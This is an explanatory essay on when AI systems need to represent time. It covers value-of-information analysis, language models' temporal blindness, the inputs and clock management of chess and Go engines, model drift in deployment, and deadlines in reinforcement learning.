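# Does an AI system need to represent time, and which tasks require it?

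## What it means to represent time, and how to tell whether a task needs it

Artificial intelligence systems differ greatly in how much they depend on information about time. A program that translates a letter can work without a clock, but a program that reminds a patient to take a pill needs one. Researchers have leaned towards two explanations for this difference. One is that a general-purpose system, which people expect to take on tasks its makers did not list in advance, has to keep track of time because planning, waiting and meeting deadlines depend on it. The other is that a purpose-built tool, made for one bounded kind of task, can leave time out and is simpler as a result.

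Researchers have long considered time important to intelligent behaviour. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) found it hard to see how anyone could deal with goal-directed behaviour, planning or causation without some way of representing time. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) begin *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* by stating that measuring time is central to intelligent behaviour. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a study of negotiating programs, treats awareness of time as core to intelligent strategic interaction. All three papers use these claims to motivate their work, and none sets out to prove them.

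Whitehead and Ballard (1991), however, argued in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* that an agent should register only what bears on its task. A robot stacking blocks can attend to two or three of them and ignore the rest, because the extra detail would only make deciding and learning harder. Their paper was not about time, but the argument applies to it too. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, call question answering, summarisation and translation "time-insensitive" because the time a user takes to type and the time a program takes to reply have little effect on whether the answer is correct. They contrast these tasks with driving, robot control and simultaneous translation, where the world changes while the program computes.

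A task can depend on the date without depending on how long the reply takes. The answer to "Who is the mayor?" is the same whether the reply takes one second or thirty, but it may change after an election. The question "Does this task need time?" is therefore too coarse until we separate the different meanings of "time".

### Five quantities and a self-model

A cook making dinner for guests deals with five different things that all go by the name of time.

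- Order is which event came before which, with no measure of how long lay between them. The cook salted the water before the pasta went in.
- Elapsed time is how long it has been since some event. The pasta has been boiling for six minutes.
- The current date is where the present moment falls on the calendar and the clock. It is Sunday evening, so the shop on the corner has shut.
- Remaining time is how long is left before a deadline or the end of a task. The guests arrive in twenty minutes.
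- The duration of one's own work is how long this particular worker takes. This cook needs fifteen minutes for a sauce that a professional makes in eight.

Some of these can be calculated from others by subtraction. A clock reading and a record of when the pasta went in give elapsed time, while a clock reading and the hour of the invitation give remaining time. The order of events gives neither, because the same sequence could take a minute or a month. No clock shows in advance how long one's own work will take, so the cook has to estimate that from earlier sauces. The cook needs this estimate to decide whether to start the sauce, because the decision requires comparing the twenty minutes left with the time needed.

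A temporal self-model is a system's representation of its own place in time: when it is running, how long it has worked, how fast it works and how long it will continue. A cook has one if she can think "I started at six, I'm slower than I planned, and I'll be at this until eight." An oven timer tracks elapsed time but has no such model. A system can therefore use a lot of temporal information without a temporal self-model. This matters because some proposals for safer AI would deliberately leave the self-model out.

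### Being affected by time and representing it

To represent time, a system must choose what to do using some state that varies with time, either inside the system or in what it receives. Changing over time is not enough. A torch dims as its battery runs down, but it doesn't use the battery's state to choose anything. A printed timetable doesn't even have a state that varies, since the marks on the page stay the same as it goes out of date.

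Elman's paper helps to show how little representing time can take. It compares two ways for a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, to handle a sequence. The usual way made time an explicit part of the input by giving the network the whole sequence at once as a row of numbers, with one slot for each event in order. Elman listed several problems with this. Something has to store the events until the row is full, the row limits how long a sequence can be, and the same pattern fills different slots if it arrives two steps later. A reader can see that 011100000 and 000111000 are the same shape shifted along, but they have little in common as inputs to a network with a separate connection for each slot.

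His alternative was to represent time by its effect on processing. The network received one item at a time, along with a copy of its own internal activity from the step before. In the simplest trial, the network had to predict the next digit in a stream of 3,000 ones and zeros, in which every third digit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched. After 600 passes, its error fell at every third digit, where a correct prediction was possible, and stayed high elsewhere. In a harder trial, the consonants b, d and g appeared in random order, followed by a fixed run of one, two and three vowels respectively. The network learned to predict the vowels and when the next consonant was due, but it couldn't predict which consonant would come, since their order was random.

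The copied activity counts as a representation because it varies as the sequence goes on and the predictions depend on it, even though no slot in this network is marked "time". It represents order and a count of steps. The same stream produces identical predictions at one letter a second or one letter a day, because nothing in the network registers wall-clock time. Elman assumed that "some clock" outside the network determines when the next item comes.

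### What the model holds and what the system holds

A cook with no sense of time can bake a loaf by using an oven timer and responding to the bell. Software can likewise rely on an external clock, a source of time outside the model, but what the model itself must do varies widely. A program that copies files every night at two needs no clock of its own if a scheduler starts it. Another program might receive the time as part of its input and have to work out what follows from it. A third might have to ask for the time, and so would need some grounds for asking.

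The outside source need not be a clock. Deverett and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error, to train an agent without any memory to reproduce intervals of up to about a second and two thirds. The agent learned to move its gaze along a fixed path across the screen, so the position of its gaze showed how much time had passed. Looking only for a stored count inside the network would miss this method of timing. Whether a task needs time is therefore a separate question from whether the model needs to store it, and the answers can differ.

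### The test

A task needs temporal information when the right action depends on time and the system can't work out that action from anything else it observes.

A task requires a system to represent time only if the right action differs between times and the current input doesn't show which action is right. A thermostat with a single target temperature doesn't need to represent time, because the right action at a given temperature is the same at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. A driver at a red light must act differently once the light changes, but the driver can see the change and so doesn't need to track how long the light has been red.

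When both halves hold, the result is state aliasing, in which situations that call for different actions look the same to the system. Whitehead and Ballard introduced the idea as perceptual aliasing and had space in mind more than time. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* describes a robot that can see only forwards, although whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to deadlines in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent with no information about the time left can't distinguish moments that differ only in that respect.

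The test gives a yes or a no. To get an amount, compare the best score a system could reach with the time against the best it could reach without:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a U(a;o,t)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left(U(a;o,t)\mid o\right)\right]$$

Here *a* is an action the system can take, *o* is everything it observes apart from time, and *t* is the relevant temporal quantity, such as the date, the seconds elapsed or the minutes left. *U(a; o, t)* is the score for taking action *a* in that situation, *E* is an average over the situations the system will meet, and "max" picks the action with the highest score. In the left-hand term, the system chooses after observing both *o* and *t*. In the right-hand term, it observes only *o*, so it must choose the one action with the best average score over the times at which *o* might occur. The difference, *V*, is the value of knowing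 the time.

The value of knowing the time cannot fall below zero, because a system that knows the time can always ignore it. The value is zero when, for each thing the system might observe, the same action is best at every time.

This is not specific to time. Decision theorists call the general quantity the value of information, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, trace to work by Howard in 1966. They use diagrams that show which facts influence which. In their definition, an observation has value if removing it lowers the best attainable score, so it has none when the system's other observations already carry everything it could contribute about the score. For example, a wristwatch doesn't help you tell whether a shop is open if you can see a lit "open" sign in the window. Everitt and colleagues also proved conversely that if the diagram does not rule out an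 observation having value, then it has value for some choice of probabilities and scores. It may still have none for those in a given task, so one has to calculate it.

### A shop that opens eight hours a day

Suppose a program only has to answer "open" or "closed" when someone asks about a shop that is open for 8 hours in every 24. It scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the question is always worded the same way.

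Suppose first that questions arrive evenly over the 24 hours of the day. Without a clock, the program's best strategy is to answer "closed" every time, which is right for 16 of those hours, or 67% of the time. With a clock it is always right, so *V* is 33 percentage points.

If the same program runs on a tablet at the shop's counter, where people can reach it only during opening hours, answering "open" is always right and a clock adds nothing. *V* falls from 33 points to zero only because people ask at different times. If half of the questions came during opening hours, *V* would be 50 points, the most this task allows.

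The value of a clock also depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose questions are again spread evenly over the day, and a customer loses 1 by going to a closed shop but 10 by staying away from an open one. Always answering "closed" loses 10 on a third of the questions, or about 3.3 on average. Always answering "open" loses 1 on two thirds of them, or about 0.67. "Open" is now the better answer without a clock, and having a clock is worth 0.67. Precision hardly matters here. With a clock ten minutes slow, the program would answer wrongly for ten minutes after opening and ten after closing, which is 20 of the day's 1,440 minutes, and would still gain about 32 of the original 33 points.

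So a task's need for time depends on its conditions of use, which partly explains why both broad answers sound reasonable. The maker of a purpose-built tool often knows those conditions and can arrange them, as with the tablet on the counter. The maker of a general-purpose system can neither know nor arrange them, and a single common kind of request with a large *V* is enough to make the lack of a clock noticeable. This is a reason to make the time available somewhere in the system, but it doesn't show that the model has to hold it or that anything needs a temporal self-model.

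### Why a language model has no built-in clock

Many of the hard cases involve large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the end and repeats. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The model receives information about each token's position, and so about order, but the text comes with no signal of how much time has passed.

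Information also carries over from one call (a single run of the model) to the next only if the software supplies it again. In a chat, the software typically resends the earlier conversation with each new message. The model receives the same tokens whether the user replies after two seconds or two weeks, unless someone has written the time into them. This is a very pure case of state aliasing. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), which tested 18 models, calls the resulting failure to allow for time between messages "temporal blindness".

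To use tokens as a clock, a model would have to multiply their number by the seconds per token, as Wang and colleagues write the relation. This fails for the user's messages, because a person may spend ten minutes on one short line or paste in a long document in a second. It would work for the model's own output if the speed were constant and the model had the figure, but Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that it does not. Two hundred tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through a commercial service with network delay and 20 on a consumer graphics card, and the prompt contains no information about which of these the model is running on. By Garikaparthi's account, a model has the usual durations of human tasks from its training text and can be given the current time, but it has no information about its own speed or the time elapsed while it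 writes.

Wang and colleagues showed six models pairs of chatbot replies, told them that the same system had written both at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% when the prompt included the token counts. This seems to show only that models can infer a duration from evidence in the prompt, much as a reader can guess that a thick book took longer to write than a pamphlet. The paper draws the more optimistic conclusion that language models can perceive the passage of time.

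The test from the shop applies directly to such models, and Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) in effect ran it in *ChronoState*. Each prompt described a situation, such as a stored copy of some data that stays valid for an hour or a background job that takes ten minutes, but left out how much time had passed. The model had to pick one of four actions, such as reusing the copy or refreshing it. In the main condition, the researchers fed the elapsed seconds into the model's internal activity through a small trained add-on, and accuracy was 93%. A model with similar training but no time input reached 55%. Since plain rules with access to the time score 100%, *V* on this set of questions is at most about 45 points. As with the shop, that figure depends on the mix of cases, which the researchers generated artificially from a short list of elapsed times. They also tested only one fairly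 small model.

They also checked that the model used the time it received. When they swapped in the elapsed time from a different example, accuracy dropped to 33%. The model had no way to detect that the time was false, and when the false time pointed to a different action among the four available, it chose that action in roughly nine cases out of ten.

A model can have the time available and not act on it. Before any of this training, the original model scored 37% whether or not the prompt stated the time. After training on prompts that stated the time in words, it scored 99%, better than the version with the hidden input. *V* measures what an ideal chooser would gain from a clock, but a given model may gain none of it. For a check as simple as whether an hour has passed, Siavoshian and colleagues recommend using ordinary code instead of the language model to compare the two numbers.

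## Chess and Go programs: tools that count moves and leave the clock to other software

A program that picks chess moves is one of the best candidates for a tool that needs no information about time. Both players see the whole board, nothing changes between turns, and the rules stay the same throughout the game. In most positions, the same move is best at any time, so knowing the time has no value. For example, if a rook can safely take an undefended queen, that is usually the best move whether it is move 12 or move 40, and whether the players reached the position in five minutes or over several months by mail.

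The exceptions come from a few rules that refer to earlier moves.

### Rules that depend on what came before

A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs for the third time (the threefold repetition rule) or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move (the fifty-move rule). A player who is winning needs to avoid both, but the pieces on the board show neither count. They also don't show whether a king has moved and returned to its starting square, which matters because castling, a joint move of king and rook, is legal only if neither piece has moved before.

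In Go, a player who captures a single stone can sometimes leave the capturing stone open to capture in turn, and the two players could then recapture forever. The ko rule prevents this by forbidding the immediate recapture. With the same arrangement of stones, a move can therefore be legal in one game and illegal in another, depending on the opponent's last move.

These are all cases of state aliasing, but most are rare. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a draw 0.5, and White is well ahead, with one move worth 0.95 points on average and another worth 0.90. In 1 of every 100 games that reach this position, the better move would complete a threefold repetition and score only 0.5. A program that tracks the game's history would play the other move in that game and gain 0.40 points, which averages to 0.004 points per game over the hundred. If this happened in 10 of every 100 games, the average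 gain would be 0.04.

### What AlphaZero receives

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who is winning and suggests moves, and a search then tries out continuations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the network's inputs as "planes", which are grids of numbers the size of the board, with 119 planes for chess.

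| Input | Planes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces in the current position and the seven before it | 96 | Show the board and the latest moves |
| Repetition count for each of those positions | 16 | Threefold repetition |
| Castling rights | 4 | Castling |
| Moves without progress | 1 | Fifty-move rule |
| Total move count | 1 | No rule of chess |
| Colour of the player to move | 1 | Whose turn it is |

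According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the past positions also cover en passant, a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opponent's pawn advances two squares. They can't cover repetition by themselves, because a position may recur dozens of moves later. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a later study of the same network, explicitly links the repetition planes to the threefold rule and the no-progress counter to the fifty-move rule.

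The total move count is the only count that Silver and colleagues don't link to a rule. It may have been useful in training, where they stopped very long games and scored them as draws, so a high count meant the game was close to being cut off.

For Go, the network receives eight positions and the colour to play, with no counters. The previous position is enough to reveal a simple ko. The network also doesn't have to recognize every illegal move, because the surrounding software sets the probability of illegal moves to zero.

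All of this information is about order and counts, so a postal game that lasts two years and an online game that lasts six minutes produce the same 119 planes if the moves are the same.

### Playing from a single position

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind later built a chess player that uses almost no game history, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave about 15 billion examples. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict those estimates. The network played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching ahead.

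The network's input was a standard line of text describing one position. It included castling rights, any possible en passant capture and the count for the fifty-move rule, but no earlier positions. The network still reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, which the paper describes as grandmaster level.

Ruoss and colleagues connect two of the program's weaknesses to the missing history. The first was that it couldn't detect a threefold repetition. They handled this outside the network, with software that checked whether each move would trigger the rule before it was played and, if so, reset the move's estimated chance of winning to 50%. This stops the program from blundering into a draw on its next move, but doesn't help it detect a draw that an opponent could force several moves later.

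The second weakness was that the network sometimes failed to win from winning positions. The training data gave every forced checkmate a score of 100%, however many moves it would take, and the network sorted its estimates into only 128 bands. In one game, a smaller version of the network, with 9 million parameters, had a checkmate in three moves and another in five, both in the top band, and it started on the slower one. The network kept no record of its plan, so it could switch to a different winning line on each turn. Each extra move carried a small risk of a mistake, so it occasionally drew or lost. As a workaround, when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of them Stockfish ranked highest.

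Ruoss and colleagues write that solving both problems requires some of the game's history. That is clearly true of repetition, but the second problem looks to me more like a fault in the scoring. A player who always chose the fastest checkmate would get one move closer to it each turn without needing to remember the plan.

It is hard to tell how much the missing history weakens the network's play. Its rating fell to 2299 in a tournament against other programs, which don't resign in lost positions as humans do, so failing to finish games may be part of the reason. The paper also suggests that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings earned against humans and against programs are hard to compare. In the same tournament, AlphaZero's position-judging network scored 1992 and the one from the engine Leela Chess Zero scored 2418, both playing without search. Those two networks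 do receive the history, but they also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the history's effect, though it does show that a program can play very well without it.

### Sharing out the minutes

Tournament chess is played with a clock, and a player who runs out of time loses. A chess engine therefore has to track its remaining time, even if it doesn't need that information to evaluate positions. In practice, a separate routine manages the time, and the network or formula that evaluates the board doesn't receive it as an input.

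The time-management routine first reads how much time is left. According to Mediocre Chess' *Time Management*, a guide to one hobby engine, both of the common protocols for connecting engines to a game send each side's remaining time after every move, so the engine needn't keep its own record. The routine then calculates how much time to use on the next move. When all the remaining moves have to fit into the remaining time, programs typically assume that the game will last another 25 to 40 moves and divide the time by that number, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Time Management*.

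With 10 minutes left and an assumed 30 moves to go, the budget is 600 / 30 = 20 seconds. After that move, 580 seconds remain. If the program again assumes 30 moves to go, the next budget is 19.3 seconds, and so on. In general, the time left after *n* moves is

$$T_n = 600 \times \left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^n$$

After 30 moves this leaves 217 seconds, more than a third of the original time. A program following the rule never quite runs out of time, but it saves a lot for moves the game may not reach. The engine Cray Blitz corrected for this by spending up to twice the normal share on its first moves after leaving its stored openings, then gradually reducing this to the normal share by the tenth.

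Finally, the search has to stop when time runs out. Engines usually search one move deep, then two, then three, so they have a best move ready whenever that happens. In Docs.rs' *timecat 1.53.0*, the code of a small engine, a single comparison stops the search once the elapsed time plus an allowance for delay reaches the limit. Many engines also adjust the time limit during the search. They may move at once if only one move is legal, or take extra "panic time" if the position suddenly looks much worse.

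Stockfish, for example, runs a routine at the start of the search that calculates bounds on the time for the current move, according to a comment in its source code. In the forum post *Move overhead*, Matthies, the programmer of a rival engine, adds that Stockfish assumes 50 moves remain unless it receives another figure, and reserves communication time for each one. At a tenth of a second per move, that would set aside 5 of the 600 seconds.

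The engine also has to allow for its own speed. Leela Chess Zero's *PR1195* describes an older version of the engine's time management, which was meant to make the search the same size on every move and use all the time by the end of the game. Two of the difficulties it lists are that the number of moves in the game isn't known in advance and that the number of positions searched per second varies, which makes it hard to convert a search size into seconds. So the engine as a whole uses remaining time, elapsed time and an estimate of its own speed, even though the part that evaluates positions uses none of them.

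The division of labour is imperfect because an evaluator with no clock input can't take time pressure into account when judging a position. A human with ten seconds left may choose a simple position over a slightly better but complicated one, or complicate the game because the opponent is short of time. Silver and colleagues avoided the problem in their matches by giving each program one minute per move, so neither side had to save time for later.

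### Tools that go out of date

A more serious objection to building tools that don't represent time is that most tools work on a world that changes, and a tool with no information about the date will operate as if nothing had changed. Chess programs don't have this problem because the rules of chess are fixed, so a network trained in 2017 would judge positions just as well today.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how often models get worse as they age. They trained four standard types of model on 32 sets of dated records, covering weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices, which made 128 combinations. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data and measured its error on data from a later date. The models got worse with age in 91% of the combinations, even though the researchers had deliberately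 left out data with abrupt changes. That percentage includes everything from mild decline to sudden failure. How a model ages depends partly on its type. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated, while a simpler linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate.

These were simulations. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in live use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or the thresholds for acting on their estimates. The study measured ranking, the chance that a system gives a patient who later has the outcome a higher risk than one who doesn't (0.5 is guessing). It also measured calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of the risk estimates is right and below 1 when they are too extreme.

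| System's task | Ranking: before use → after month 6 | Calibration slope: before use → after month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict transfer to intensive care | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 |
| Predict sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| Support diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 |
| Predict harm within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 |

In their first six months, the intensive-care and sepsis systems ranked patients almost as well as before, but their risk estimates had already drifted. That matters on a ward where staff act when the estimate passes a fixed threshold.

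The date alone would probably have done little for these systems, because a model that received it would still have no information about what the hospital had changed since its training. The decline was associated much more with missing and late data, such as laboratory results still pending when the system made its prediction, than with changes in who the patients were. This was an observational study of one organisation, so it can't prove that the data problems caused the decline, but it gives a plausible picture of how these systems age.

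Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested more directly whether a model can anticipate change from its own earlier versions. On news summarisation, a model trained once in January 2012 had 30% higher perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on later months than one updated monthly. The researchers then tried to build a future model from the sequence of earlier ones, by averaging their parameters or by continuing the direction in which the parameters had been moving. Across several tasks, no method consistently beat using the latest model.

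So the remedy is new data, which a tool's maintainers can supply. They know the date and when they last trained the model, and they can retrain it without giving it any representation of time. I think this reply mostly succeeds for a tool that doesn't otherwise need the date. The model and its maintainers together are then the system that has to keep track of time.

The maintainers still have to decide when to act. The tool's past record can help guide them. *Drift Happens* (2026) plots models' scores against their distance in time from the training cutoff, the date their training data ends. But a fixed maintenance schedule would miss sudden changes and waste effort when little is changing. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) instead treats maintenance as a trade-off. The maintainers watch for signs of drift and try to keep reliability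 steady while limiting the total resources used for interventions.

Detecting drift also takes time. In Kopanitsa's study, the outcomes needed to check the diagnostic system typically arrived two to eight weeks later, whereas missing and delayed inputs were visible at once. Retraining carries risks too, including the loss of things the model had learned, and Vela and colleagues report that healthcare has often avoided automatic retraining for such reasons. Madaan and colleagues consider frequent retraining of very large models too expensive to be practical. Some tools also have no maintainers, so a model that someone downloaded three years ago and never updated will keep giving answers from that time.

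## Learning agents with a time limit: when the time remaining changes the right action

Most programs that learn by trial and error face a cut-off like the one on AlphaZero's longest training games. The cut-off may be part of the task, like the final whistle in football, or researchers may have added it only to keep training manageable. An agent (a system that acts repeatedly, with each action affecting what it meets next) needs the time remaining if the cut-off is part of the task, but can do better without that information if the cut-off was added only for training.

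### With and without a deadline

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The process has the Markov property if those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The arrangement of pieces on a chessboard doesn't have this property, because rules such as threefold repetition depend on earlier positions.

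Suppose first that the agent goes on acting forever. Its score is the sum of its future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If the rewards, the probabilities and γ stay fixed, at least one of the best policies does not depend on the time. Kaelbling and colleagues credit this result to Bellman in 1957.

To see why it holds, compare an agent that reaches some state at step 10 with one that reaches the same state at step 10,000. Both have the same endless future ahead, with the same odds and the same rewards. Seen from the start, the later agent's rewards are worth less, but they shrink by the same proportion whichever action it takes, so the best action is still the best. The equation for the best attainable value of a state *s* therefore contains no step number:

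$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \right]$$

Here *R* is the immediate reward for action *a*, and *T* is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*.

Kaelbling and colleagues mention that γ can also stand for the probability of running for another step. With γ at 0.99, the agent would have a 1% chance of stopping after each step and would last about 100 more steps on average, however long it had already run. So an agent that may stop at any moment doesn't need a clock if its chance of stopping never changes.

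A fixed deadline does change that chance, from nothing to certainty. If the agent has exactly *H* steps, two visits to the same state can differ in how much the agent still has time to do. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard method for finding the best policy, which is to work backwards from the end. On the last step, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. On the step before, it is the one with the highest total of immediate reward and expected value of the state it leads to, which the previous calculation has just supplied. In symbols,

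$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}(s')\right], \qquad V_{H+1} = 0$$

where *Q* is the value of taking action *a* at step *h*, and *V* at any step is the highest *Q* available there. The calculation produces a separate rule for each step. Those rules may all turn out to be the same, so a deadline makes it possible for the time to matter without guaranteeing it.

In a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the best path depends on how many steps the agent has. The agent chooses once among three paths, which start to give points at different times and at different rates. With five steps, the paths earn 6, 0 and 0 points, so the first is best. With ten steps, they would earn 16, 50 and 44, so the second is best. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that the best fixed policy can be worth significantly less than the best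 policy that changes with time.

The time left also affects how much an agent should experiment. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a gambler with a fixed number of pulls on several machines whose odds are unknown. The gambler should explore more when more pulls remain, because there are more chances to use what they learn. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for agents with a limited number of steps to explore an unfamiliar environment. Their best exploration policy changes over time, because they may enter states that they can't leave.

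### Jumping at the last moment

Control theorists had long taken deadlines into account in this way, but Pardo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked them, even when designing popular benchmarks. For tasks with a real deadline, they proposed including the time remaining in the agent's input, which they call "time-awareness".

Their simplest example is the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A. On each step it can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it cannot leave and loses 1 point on every later step. The episode (one run of the task) ends after *T* steps. With *T* = 5, the totals are as follows:

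| Agent jumps on step | Reward for jumping | Cost of later steps in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with the time remaining can stay for four steps, jump on the fifth and earn 1. For a time-blind agent, state A looks the same on every step, which makes this another case of state aliasing. If its policy depends only on what it currently observes, all it can do is jump with some fixed probability *p* on each step. Its average total is then

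$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} p(1-p)^{k-1}\,\bigl[1-(T-k)\bigr]$$

With *T* = 5 and *p* = 0.1, this comes to about −0.5.

When *T* is 3 or more, no choice of *p* does better than always staying in A. The agent gains only if it jumps on the last step. But it is at least as likely to jump two steps earlier, because it has to stay in A for fewer steps first, and that jump loses as much as a last-step jump gains. Jumping on the second-to-last step earns nothing, and jumping before the third-to-last step loses more.

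With *T* = 2 there is no "two steps before", so the argument fails. An agent scores 0 if it jumps on the first step and 1 if it waits and jumps on the second, so its average is *p*(1 − *p*). An agent that flips a coin on each step therefore earns 0.25 on average. This is a small exception to the paper's statement that staying in place is the best a time-blind agent can do whenever *T* is greater than 1. The paper is still right that such an agent can't master the task, since 0.25 is well below the maximum of 1.

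Pardo and colleagues note that if the time limit never varies, the agent needs only the elapsed time, which it could measure for itself from the start of the episode. A program with enough memory to count to five could solve this version of the problem.

### When only the learning needs the time

In the Two-Goal Gridworld, an agent starts in a random cell of a small grid and has three steps. Reaching the top-right corner earns 50 points and reaching the bottom-left earns 20. The agent loses 1 point for each move and none for staying still.

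Pardo and colleagues used Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table estimating the value of each action in each cell. It learns by bootstrapping, which means updating the estimate for one cell partly from its existing estimate for the next. The time-aware agent had a separate table for each step. It learned to go to the nearest goal when it had enough time and otherwise to stay where it was. The time-blind agent had a single table and always set off for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time.

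The error comes from averaging over whether the episode ends. The time-blind agent correctly values a cell next to the 50-point goal at 49. For cells further out, it treats the end of the episode as a random event that happens on a third of its moves, and on the other two thirds it bases the cell's value on that of the next cell. By the formula in the paper, a cell two moves from the goal is then worth about 31, one three moves away about 20, and one four moves away about 12. But the agent has only three steps, so if it starts four moves away and heads for the large goal, it can't get there and loses 3 points.

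The best policy in this task doesn't depend on the time. An agent that starts within three moves of a goal and goes straight to it never runs out of steps, and an agent that starts further away should never move, so the cell alone determines the right action. The time still helps during learning, because without it this agent learns a false table. Methods that learn only from the completed total of each episode avoid this error, as Pardo and colleagues point out, though they still can't solve the Last Moment problem without the time.

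### Overtaking, walking and running out of time

In the Queue of Cars, the time remaining matters to the finished policy as well. The agent drives a car stuck in a slow line, nine places from an exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving forward one place, or try to overtake, with an 80% chance of moving forward and a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. It earns 1 point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise.

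Working backwards gives the best choice when the car is one place from the exit, assuming the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts leave the car where it was.

| Steps left | Chance of success if it stays in the queue now | Chance of success if it overtakes now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% |

The driver should take the risk with one step left but wait with two or more, because there will still be time to overtake later if the queue doesn't move. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the full problem with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used learning method based on neural networks. The time-aware agent learned to adapt its risk to its position and the time left. Agents that weren't given the time left could only learn a fixed mix of safe and dangerous actions for each position, and they learned different inferior mixes depending on the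 random numbers at the start of training.

They then compared PPO with and without the time remaining on 19 simulated control tasks, most of which involve making a jointed body walk, hop, swim or balance. The only change was one extra number in the input, which ran from −1 to 1 over the episode. Episodes lasted 50 steps in one task and 1,000 in the others, and each agent trained from ten random starting points.

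Time-awareness made learning better and more stable on several of the tasks, though the benefit varied. With γ at 0.99, the time-aware and time-blind agents often improved together at first, and then the time-blind agent levelled off. In some tasks this happened because an agent early in training falls over long before the time limit, so the limit disrupts its estimates only once it walks well enough to reach it often. With γ at 1, so that distant rewards counted in full, the time-blind agents' training often went badly wrong.

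Time-blind agents still often do fairly well, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it. The agent may observe something that tracks time, such as how far it has walked, or it may rarely meet the same state at different times. A low γ also helps, because it reduces the weight of rewards beyond the next few hundred steps.

### The robot that dives at the finish

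In Hopper, one of the 19 tasks, a simulated one-legged robot earns rewards for moving forward. In a version with 300-step episodes, the time-aware agent hopped efficiently and then, just before time ran out, threw itself forward to gain a little more distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

The dive is the right action in a race of exactly 300 steps, but a serious mistake for a robot that should keep going. The training rewarded distance over 300 steps, and the agent learned to use the time to increase that distance. The harm comes from then using the agent for a different task. This is consistent with the rule that knowing the time can't lower the best attainable score, because that rule holds for a single way of scoring.

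In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) give a similar example with a racing car. If the race ends after the last lap, it doesn't matter if the car is about to crash as it crosses the finish line. But if the researchers merely stop watching after that lap, the car should drive a little slower and more safely, as though it had to keep racing.

Training without a time limit would avoid the problem, but it is often less efficient than training in short episodes. Each restart gives the agent a new situation to learn from, while an agent that never restarts may spend a long time in one part of its world. Hiding the time remaining from the agent isn't enough, because the learning rule would still treat the end of each episode as the end of all reward, and the agent would get contradictory training signals about states that look the same.

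### Learning from an episode that stopped early

The solution that Pardo and colleagues propose is partial-episode bootstrapping. After each step, the learning rule moves its estimate of the current state's value towards a target *y*:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time-out} \end{cases}$$

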